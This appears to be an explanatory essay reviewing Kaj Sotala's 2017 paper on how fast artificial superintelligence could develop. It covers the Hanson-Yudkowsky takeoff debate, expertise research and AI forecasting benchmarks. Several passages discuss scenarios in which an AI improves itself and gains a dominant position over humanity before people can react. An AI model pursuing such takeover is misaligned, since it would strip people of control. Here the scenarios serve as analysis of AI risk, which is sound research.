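# Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper on how quickly artificial superintelligence could develop

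## The dispute over takeoff speed and the research on expertise

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is a 2017 paper in *Physica Scripta* by Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute. Sotala uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. He concludes that prediction has real limits, but that they leave room for AI to outperform people substantially in many domains. He thinks this could happen very quickly, depending on how soon better algorithms and hardware arrive.

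Sotala's paper exists as an early preprint with the same title, Sotala (2016), and as a manuscript he revised after peer review. The revised manuscript is the paper proper, and it makes more cautious claims about speed. Sotala asks how quickly superintelligence could develop because the answer affects how people should prepare. If AI could become powerful enough to take control before anyone had time to react, they would have to prepare very differently than if it improved over many decades and never got far past the human level.

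### The 2008 debate

Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff usually means days to months and a slow one years to decades. The best-known dispute about takeoff speed ran in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is the informal name for the very fast, local takeoff that Yudkowsky expected, driven by an AI improving itself.

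Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean a quicker takeoff than the term usually implies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, quotes him as meaning weeks or hours, after which one AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around". In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described the claim he was disputing as the claim that a cheap, unnoticed AI of low ability becomes enormously powerful over something like a weekend.

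Yudkowsky based his case on optimization, his term for hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms will almost never produce anything that travels, yet engineers reliably design vehicles that do. Natural selection is also an optimizer, though a much slower one. In both cases, Yudkowsky distinguished the optimizing process from its products. Selection produced cats and eyes, but its products hardly ever changed how selection works. People have invented sciences and machines without ever rewriting the brain that invents them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such separation. Each improvement could make it better at finding the next, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect past growth curves to continue.

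An obvious objection to a fast takeoff is that each further improvement in intelligence might require exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that in human evolution, selection pressure had stayed roughly constant and brains had kept improving without each step taking vastly longer than the last. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's premise, suggesting that evolution might have been slowly collecting a library of reusable design parts and so becoming more efficient all along. In that case, the steady improvement of brains would be weak evidence about diminishing returns.

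Hanson began his own argument with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. He expected few people to find the plan plausible, but the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team showed a San Francisco audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with gains spreading among many actors. He thought farming and industry had spread like that largely because information leaks and competitors copy the best.

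Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better raises performance by 2.5%, which may not be enough for the team to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Copying and pasting speeds up typing, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not improve.

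Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what should count as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on models of innovation and growth that economists had tested in many settings. Yudkowsky objected that unmodified human brains had done the research in all those settings. This seems to me the crux, because an AI that does research changes something that was constant throughout the economic record. But in 2008 nobody had any record of that situation on which to test a rival theory.

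Sotala later wrote the summary of the debate that appears in the collected volume. In it, he says Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Bostrom made the case for a fast takeoff at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a scenario in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity. He and Vincent Müller also surveyed AI experts, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. Yudkowsky's scenario takes only weeks or hours, so the same experts' odds on it could only have been equal or lower.

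Neither text of Sotala's paper mentions Hanson by name. Sotala knew Hanson's side of the debate, since Luke Muehlhauser asked him for the summary in the spring of 2012, according to Wei Dai's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The paper takes the case for a fast takeoff from Bostrom, a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008, and Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), which develops his side of the debate further. It therefore doesn't directly answer Hanson's economic argument. Sotala comes closest in his conclusions, where he notes that a general AI would arrive in a world already full of sophisticated narrow AI, some of which people could use to detect and respond to it. He calls this an important question but leaves it outside the paper's scope.

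### The argument from limits to prediction

Sotala mainly answers the skeptics M. Anderson, who wrote a magazine article in 2010, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who discussed Bostrom's book on his blog in 2016. They argue that extra intelligence would help very little past a certain point, because acting well requires some idea of what will happen, and the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks.

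Weather forecasters, for example, have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in their estimate of its initial state grow. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial error would add two days of useful forecast, and adding twenty days would require an initial estimate about a thousand times as accurate. In general, if an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), the forecast stays within a tolerance δ until t = (1/λ)·ln(δ/ε), so each tenfold gain in accuracy adds the same number of days.

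Lawrence made a similar point about computation. In the passage that Sotala quotes in the preprint, Lawrence wrote that reducing a model's uncertainty takes exponentially more computing, and that beyond some horizon more computing does not help at all. He inferred that there is probably "a limit on the degree to which an entity can be intelligent".

Sotala accepts that such limits exist and that they would also apply to predicting human societies. He first replies that the limits need not be near the human level, and that their existence does not imply that AI would take long to go from below human ability to above it.

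That is logically sound, but it shows only that the two views are compatible. A follower of Lawrence could answer that if each extension of the horizon takes exponentially more computing power, an AI with vastly more of it would still forecast only slightly further ahead than a good human forecaster. Sotala has a better reply in his conclusions, where he gives up on the fictional mastermind whose single plan covers every contingency. Expert players of most games can't work out a win from the first move either. They beat novices because they respond better as the game develops. That kind of advantage depends on many short forecasts, each followed by a correction, so the difficulty of long forecasts matters much less. It would still matter for decisions whose results appear only years later, with no chance to change course in the meantime.

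### Intelligence as prediction

Both sides of this exchange treat intelligence as largely a matter of prediction. Sotala added a section to the revised manuscript to justify this. It starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter had collected some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and argued that theirs captured what the others had in common. Their definition does not mention reasoning, planning or learning quickly. They answered that it already covers these abilities because they help humans achieve goals, and that it also leaves room for minds that reach their goals by other means.

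Their formal version has an agent interact with an environment in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, and it loses reward until it finds out. Sotala therefore takes the definition to be about learning to predict, with an agent being more intelligent the fewer observations it needs to work out which of its actions will bring the most reward. His first question is then how much better than humans AI could get at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions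 best further its goals.

This fits some of Bostrom's examples of differences in the quality of minds. An animal trained intensively by humans may still fall short of human performance because it cannot turn what it observes into the right predictions. But the definition leaves out two things that matter for takeoff. Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for how much computing the agent uses, and Lawrence's objection was largely about computing requirements. The definition also leaves out whether an agent that knows the best action has the money, machines or access to carry it out. Sotala returns to the first point in his conclusions, where he grants that the available hardware could limit what an AI can do.

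Sotala also assumed that human expertise can be accurately described as predicting which actions best further one's goals, which let him use psychology as evidence. He would have preferred a precise theory from AI research of how a mind acquires capabilities, but judged that the field did not yet have one.

### How experts know what to do

Drawing on the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, Sotala describes expertise as consisting of good mental representations, the structures in an expert's mind that they use to understand what a situation means, what to expect and what to do. Klein found that novices are more likely than experts to weigh every option carefully, although people often imagine that good decisions are made this way. Novices do not know which facts matter and often choose badly anyway.

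In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert first recognizes a situation as familiar, such as a typical garage fire. The expert then knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what to expect next and how such situations are usually handled. Ideally, the expert knows immediately what to do.

Klein illustrates what happens when expectations fail with a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-story house. The water had little effect. The room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and oddly quiet for such heat. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed as soon as they left. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In Klein's account, he had automatically compared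 the scene with his representation of a kitchen fire and felt the mismatch only as unease. The story illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because it is a single case explained in an interview afterward, and a false alarm would have been less likely to end up in a book.

If a situation is unfamiliar, the expert may have to simulate it, working out step by step how it arose or how it would develop under different actions. A firefighter planning a rescue might picture attaching a harness to a particular part of the victim's body and consider whether it would put dangerous force on that part. Simulation also depends on representations, which supply the options worth trying and their likely effects.

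Practice builds these representations only if it comes with feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers agreed that experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots, and others in which they perform badly, such as parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster repeats the same task using the same criteria and soon learns whether the forecast was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time, with no clear lesson from the last one, and may never find out whether a judgment was correct.

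Feedback helps only if the domain has a pattern to learn. Klein's trust in experts put him at odds with Daniel Kahneman, whose field had documented how often experts go wrong. In 2009 the two published a paper on where they agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted if the domain has high validity, meaning stable links between observable cues and later events, and if the person has had prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. They rated medicine and firefighting as fairly valid, and long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual stock prices as having practically no validity. Poker and warfare are valid but uncertain, because good moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee the result.

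Kahneman and Klein did not say how long "long-term" is. Sotala adds, drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work and his tournament of "superforecasters", that people can predict political events reasonably accurately up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls toward chance at three to five years.

Low validity could be an objection to Sotala's argument, because an AI cannot learn a domain without stable cues any more than a person can. He answers that validity depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, and it became a much more valid field when meteorologists developed the theory they needed to know what to measure. The example shows that validity can be low for today's experts because they have not discovered the cues, but it does not show how often this happens. Kahneman and Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized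 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and it is hard to see what cue anyone could have missed in that case.

### From human experts to AI

Sotala argues that the research also applies to AI because no intelligence, human or artificial, can calculate every possibility, so both have to learn regularities and exploit them. He points to deep learning, in which a system discovers which features of the data matter, much as an expert learns which cues to watch. In the preprint, he expected AI to develop roughly human-like representations because those of experts are in a sense optimal. In the revised manuscript, he writes of an AI's "models" instead and allows that they may differ from human representations. His argument needs only the weaker claim that roughly human-like models would be enough for superhuman ability if an AI could build more of them or use them better.

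The rest of the paper therefore covers simulation and pattern recognition (learning which cues predict which outcomes). This division rests on an analogy with human expertise, which Sotala supports partly by saying that nobody had presented a serious alternative account of expertise. The lack of an alternative is a reason to use the account until a better one appears, but a weak reason to expect it to hold for machines.

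### What kind of claims these are

Sotala writes almost entirely about what could happen and gives no dates. He says AI "could still substantially improve on human intelligence" and that a rapid rise in its real-world capabilities "cannot be ruled out". The closest he comes to a probability is "a reasonable chance" that AI would substantially outperform humans in many domains, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky attached numbers to a described event.

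It is reasonable for a paper on feasibility to claim that a fast takeoff is possible, but the claim is hard to test. A slow takeoff would not refute it, and a fast one would confirm it, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to human expertise. Later events can test the steps of the argument more directly, beginning with whether a machine can forecast world events better than the best human forecasters.

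## Could AI predict events better than human experts?

Sotala compares human expertise to deep learning. An expert learns the smallest set of cues that shows what to do in a situation, and deep learning likewise finds the features that engineers of older systems had to choose by hand. He also compares expertise to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards to estimate how valuable a state of the world is and acts to reach valuable states. Similarly, a diver learns what a good dive feels like and tries to reproduce the feeling.

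In the preprint, Sotala expected an AI's representations to be roughly human-like, but he softened this claim after review. He granted that the machine-learning systems of the time had much more limited models than people do, and that engineers design them to run well on existing hardware rather than to resemble brains. He still thought it likely that "at least a subset" of an AI's models would resemble an expert's, because he saw no advantage in using more data than a correct decision requires.

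Ignoring extra cues helps only if considering them takes time or effort, as it does for a firefighter with seconds to decide. A network that processes thousands of weak cues at once has less reason to ignore them, and they may make it more accurate. This weakens the comparison between networks and human experts but barely affects the paper's argument, which requires only models about as good as an expert's.

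In his "fast-thinking dog" argument, the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that faster computers need not become smarter than people, since a dog would never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, used Sotala's argument to reply that powerful mental representations might let an AI surpass humans in the quality of its thinking as well as its speed. A dog does lack the representations that chess requires, and more time won't supply them. But Everitt and colleagues assume that an AI can acquire the right representations, and some learners, like Walsh's dog, can't.

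### The argument from larger simulations

Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to contain only about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. One of his cases is a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and got much of the forecast right. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and mostly followed their ideological leanings. The professor's main error was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. A forecaster using an explicit simulation can correct this error by adding the government's caution as a fourth factor.

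Klein suspected that the limit comes from working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. Sotala saw signs of the same limit in the superforecasters, the most accurate participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournament. One of them considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014. The kingdom had reserves large enough to live with low prices, but it needed money for social spending, and its rulers might also have thought cuts would be futile. The forecaster concluded that the answer "feels no-ish, 80%". That was correct, but Sotala took "feels" as a sign that the forecaster had not simulated how these factors affected one another using rules that someone could inspect and revise.

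An AI with more working memory than human experts might predict events better by combining different kinds of model into one. Computer models already handled tens of thousands of variables when Sotala wrote, but he expected that combining very different kinds of model would take much more memory and computing power. He also warned that adding memory chips would not be enough, because people with better working memory may just be better at telling relevant information from irrelevant, which is closer to a software problem.

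Sotala thought an AI could also divide its attention. His example is Bill Flack, a superforecaster who had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. Flack began by reading about polonium testing, because polonium decays quickly and Arafat had been dead for years. Once satisfied that a test could still find it, he listed how it might have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each additional possibility made a positive result more likely. For example, if three independent possibilities each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. Flack then asked what each possibility required. Israel would have needed to have polonium, have a way to deliver it, and want Arafat dead enough to accept a big risk.

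A person who stops to study one detail, such as polonium, has to keep the overall question in mind and decide when to move on. Sotala proposed that an AI could assign each line of inquiry to a separate process and have a main process combine the findings. He illustrated this with LIDA, a computer model of the human mind in which small pieces of code compete for attention and the winners determine the next action. In his variant, every piece of code that competes strongly enough gets its own stream of attention. The streams share what they learn through a common memory, and a supervising stream divides resources among them.

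### What the superforecasters show

Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for each possible outcome. In the version Sotala uses, a perfect forecast scores 0, always answering 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible forecast scores 2. The 80% "no" on Saudi Arabia scored (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If the Saudis had agreed to the cuts, it would have scored (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32.

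In the tournament's first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. For the second year, Sotala gives the superforecasters a score of 0.07, citing a 2014 paper by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. The whole drop can't be attributed to a gain in skill, because the second year had different questions and scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. To average 0.07, a forecaster whose confidence matches their accuracy has to be about 96% sure on a typical question, which is possible only if most outcomes are fairly clear in advance. The organizers also put the superforecasters on teams together in the second year.

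Teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala expected an AI's parallel streams to gain more than this, because members of a human team each have to read much of the same material and can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read.

He also repeats, with warranted caution, a claim that the superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The claim comes from an unnamed participant's remark to a *Washington Post* columnist. Tetlock believes it, but the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

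The most useful result for Sotala is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so he thinks they probably didn't consider far more factors than the others. This is evidence against the view that predicting further ahead always takes exponentially more work.

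But it also weakens his case for larger simulations. If superforecasters did so well without considering many more factors, they probably chose and weighed their factors better, so their success is weak evidence for how much a simulation with a thousand factors would add. Sotala's best evidence that finer analysis still improves predictions is that superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%. He suggests that weighing more considerations could make forecasts even more precise.

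None of this shows where the limit on forecasting accuracy lies. Differences among people show that most of them are below it, but the best forecasters could be just below it or far below it. Going from 100 days to 300 tripled the forecasting horizon, and tripling it again would extend it to about two and a half years. That is close to the three to five years at which, as Sotala notes, accuracy falls toward chance, so the second tripling could be far harder than the first.

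### AI systems against superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists, so matching them may not mean matching experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence that it does. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about risks such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

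The institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no AI model can have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI, a research group, divides them into "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that the best language models did worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and would be twice as large on Sotala's. Models were improving by about 0.016 points a year,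 and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Success on these questions matters more because they often concern one-off events that require judgment, while a machine can do well on dataset questions by looking up past figures and working out how often something happens.

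The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

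On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had beaten it after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, so their nearly equal scores may partly reflect the price they were both given.

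The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and bots answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, 10 professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the 10 bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts into one.

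If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 · ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to yes and p is the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
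| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the gap is far too small to show that humans were ahead (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The bots' scores fell for part of this period even as language models improved, so a single round is weak evidence. But the two contests gave similar results despite having different weaknesses. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months.

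Some of the questions are trivial. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another AI forecasting system, criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus series for including podcast rankings. Ideally, Sotala's claim about capability would be tested on questions where a better forecast changes what someone does.

AI has so far matched the best human forecasters but not clearly beaten them. Sotala argued that it could do substantially better, but that question remains open. If AI systems keep improving at their recent rate, that would show that superforecasters were well below the limit of how well events can be predicted. If AI systems only match the best people for years, despite better models and more computing power, that would support Lawrence's view that prediction soon reaches its limits.

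### Parallel research

Several leading systems look much like Sotala's sketch of parallel attention. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The bot that won the spring 2026 round at Metaculus runs several research processes at once.

This surrounding software seems to have become more important. Metaculus enters its own bots, which generally run an internet search and use one standard prompt. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes a similar point about Metaculus's chart of off-the-shelf models, which were still far behind the professionals in May 2026. Neither comparison isolates the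 effect of parallel research, because the specialized bots also differ in which language models they use and how they combine them.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) gives a reason to think capacity matters. A year earlier, he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind while working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

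More streams don't always help. In the spring round, teams of up to about 10 bots performed similarly well, and larger ones did worse. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. But the larger teams included weaker bots, so these results show the effect of adding weak members more than any limit to dividing up the work.

Anthropic tested something closer to Sotala's proposal in 2025. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends subagents to work on parts of it simultaneously. On the company's internal research test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the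 benefit may therefore come from using more computing power on each question, which fits Sotala's warning that hardware limits how large an AI's simulations can be. The engineers found the approach less suitable for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, and simulating world events is often such a task.

### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of the limits to prediction, because forecasters can check their results every day and meteorologists have long studied how errors grow. In 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GenCast, a system that learned to forecast up to 15 days ahead from four decades of weather records. It beat the leading conventional ensemble forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

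The conventional weather forecast computes the physics of the atmosphere step by step, and is the kind of large, explicit simulation that Sotala hoped AI would build. GenCast instead learned patterns from past weather, and it did better. An AI may therefore not need explicit rules to outperform a simulation, though people would then have no such rules to inspect and revise.

Meteorologists have usually put the horizon for weather forecasts at about two weeks, and better forecasts within 15 days don't extend it. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested that limit with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind system. They adjusted its estimate of the starting weather until the forecast matched what had later happened. Errors at 10 days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. Nobody could make real forecasts this way, since it requires knowing the outcome. The result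 still suggests that better measurements might extend the horizon, provided that GraphCast correctly represents how small errors grow.

There is reason to doubt that it does. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions in Pangu-Weather, a similar system from Huawei. In the real atmosphere such errors should grow very fast at first, and this growth sets the limit. Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce it, so its forecasts would wrongly imply that weather has no such limit. If GraphCast has the same fault, Vonich and Hakim's 30-day estimate could be too optimistic. Learned models have improved forecasts within the predictable period, but they have not shown that the period is much longer than meteorologists thought.

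### Forecasts for choosing actions

Intelligence in Sotala's sense requires conditional forecasts, which are about what will happen if someone does one thing rather than another. Most contest questions are about what will happen, without any such condition. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on these traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. His example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

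Conditional forecasts are hard to score. If someone forecasts what would follow a Democratic victory and the Democrats lose, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Human and AI forecasters therefore get much less feedback to learn from. An AI can get around this problem where it can try an action many times and compare the results, but it can't rerun an election.

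## Could AI learn from recorded data without long contact with the world?

An AI cannot forecast well until it has learned which cues matter, so the speed of a takeoff depends partly on how quickly the AI can learn. Sotala argues that an AI could learn faster than any person and could do much of this learning from existing records, without waiting for feedback from the world.

### Biological limits on learning

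People differ widely in how fast they learn. Child prodigies perform like adult professionals before adolescence, without time for comparable training. In a study of children learning instruments, some made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece, apparently because they remembered where they had gone wrong. Slower learners either missed their mistakes or forgot them. Chess players improve most by predicting a grandmaster's moves and working out what they overlooked, but they can't keep this up for long. Sotala suggests that an AI with enough computing power could study everything it observes this closely.

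Sotala then asks whether human learning is already near its ceiling. Several things limit the brain regardless of how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal restricts its volume, its cells use a lot of energy, and signals travel slowly between them. Larger brains also devote a larger share of their volume to wiring. He expects sharply diminishing returns to intelligence at some point, but sees no obvious reason why they should begin exactly at the level humans reached.

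The two points are connected, however, because selection favors a larger brain only as long as the added benefit, B′(x), exceeds the added cost, C′(x). Growth stops near the size x at which the two are equal, so any decline in the added benefit helps determine that size. A machine with lower costs could still gain from growing further, but how much further depends on how steeply the benefits fall, which can't be determined from a list of biological costs. Sotala partly allows for this when he says that returns may have been diminishing all along. But selection acts only on benefits to survival and reproduction, so returns could still be steep for abilities that our ancestors rarely needed, such as proving theorems.

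Wiring may also constrain machines. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) notes that network diameter stays at about 2.6 steps across mammal brains whose volumes vary 10,000-fold. Larger brains maintain this diameter by having more connections per neuron. In a simple random network with that diameter, total connections would grow roughly as N^1.38, where N is the number of neurons, so ten times the neurons would need about 24 times the connections. That makes growth harder but doesn't rule it out, and Hibbard makes the point only on the condition that mammal brains are a good guide to how intelligence works.

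### The study of precocious youth

Sotala's evidence that returns have not run out within the human range comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 gifted people since the 1970s. Most took the SAT, a test for college applicants, at 12 or 13. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, reported how they were doing about 20 years later. These are the figures Sotala uses for patents:

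| Group | Share with a patent |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 3.8% |
| General population | 1% |

The two quarters also differed in how many held tenure at a leading American university, at 3% and 0.4%.

The 19% covers only people who reached the one-in-10,000 level on the mathematics test. Including those who qualified on verbal ability lowers the figure to 14.5%. The one-in-10,000 group also took the test up to a decade later than the people in the two quarters, so ability may not explain the whole difference. The comparison between the two quarters avoids most of this problem because Lubinski and Benbow drew both from the same cohorts.

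People also compete for patents and tenured posts. An inventor who is slightly quicker than a rival may get the whole patent, so twice as many patents need not reflect twice the ability. Career choice also affects who gets patents. The study also followed graduate students at top science and engineering programs, and 26.6% of them held patents, a higher share than in the one-in-10,000 group. These are correlations within the human range, and none of them measures how fast anyone learns.

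Sotala leaves out a finding from Lubinski and Benbow that comes closer to measuring learning speed. At summer programs, adolescents in the top 1 in 200 could learn a full high school course in three weeks, and those in the top 1 in 10,000 could learn at least twice as much. This supports his claim better than the patents do, since it suggests that learning speed keeps rising to the top of the human range, though it can't show what happens beyond that range.

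### Hibbard's objection and AlphaGo

Even an AI that learns very quickly might have to wait for something to learn from. Hibbard thought a fast takeoff unlikely because intelligence depends on both computing resources and knowledge. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing on a scale that few institutions could afford and to use it fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for an explosive increase in computing or efficiency. He argued that knowledge could not increase explosively either, because gaining it "requires interaction with the world".

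Sotala agrees that expertise requires feedback but replies that recorded material can provide it. A chess player can get feedback without playing anyone by covering up a grandmaster's next move, predicting it and then looking. Chess players spend more time on this than on matches. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, likewise learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. An AI can also study many games at once.

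In October 2017, the month Sotala's paper came out, DeepMind strengthened his case with AlphaGo Zero. It learned Go from the rules alone, without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

But Go is an unusually favorable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly, so self-play always gives correct feedback about who won. Sotala acknowledges that an AI simulating a conversation would only be testing its model of people against itself, and would need outside data to find out where the model was wrong. He answers that the internet already holds enormous records of people interacting, in videos, forums, mailing lists and blogs. He adds that an AI could learn mathematics and software security largely without outside contact. He concedes that physics would probably need new experiments,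 though an AI might gain enough capability from the easier fields alone.

### Learning about people from online records

Sotala's early evidence came from Facebook "likes". In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used likes to predict traits such as sexual orientation. No expert would have guessed some of the cues. For example, men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared predictions from likes with judgments by participants' friends. The computer's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with participants' own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

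A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation between people, and a personality score is not a forecast of what someone will do. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested a harder task. They gave 160 teams detailed records on several thousand families and asked them to predict how the children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. Machine learning did not find patterns subtle enough to make individual lives a high-validity domain, though larger datasets might help.

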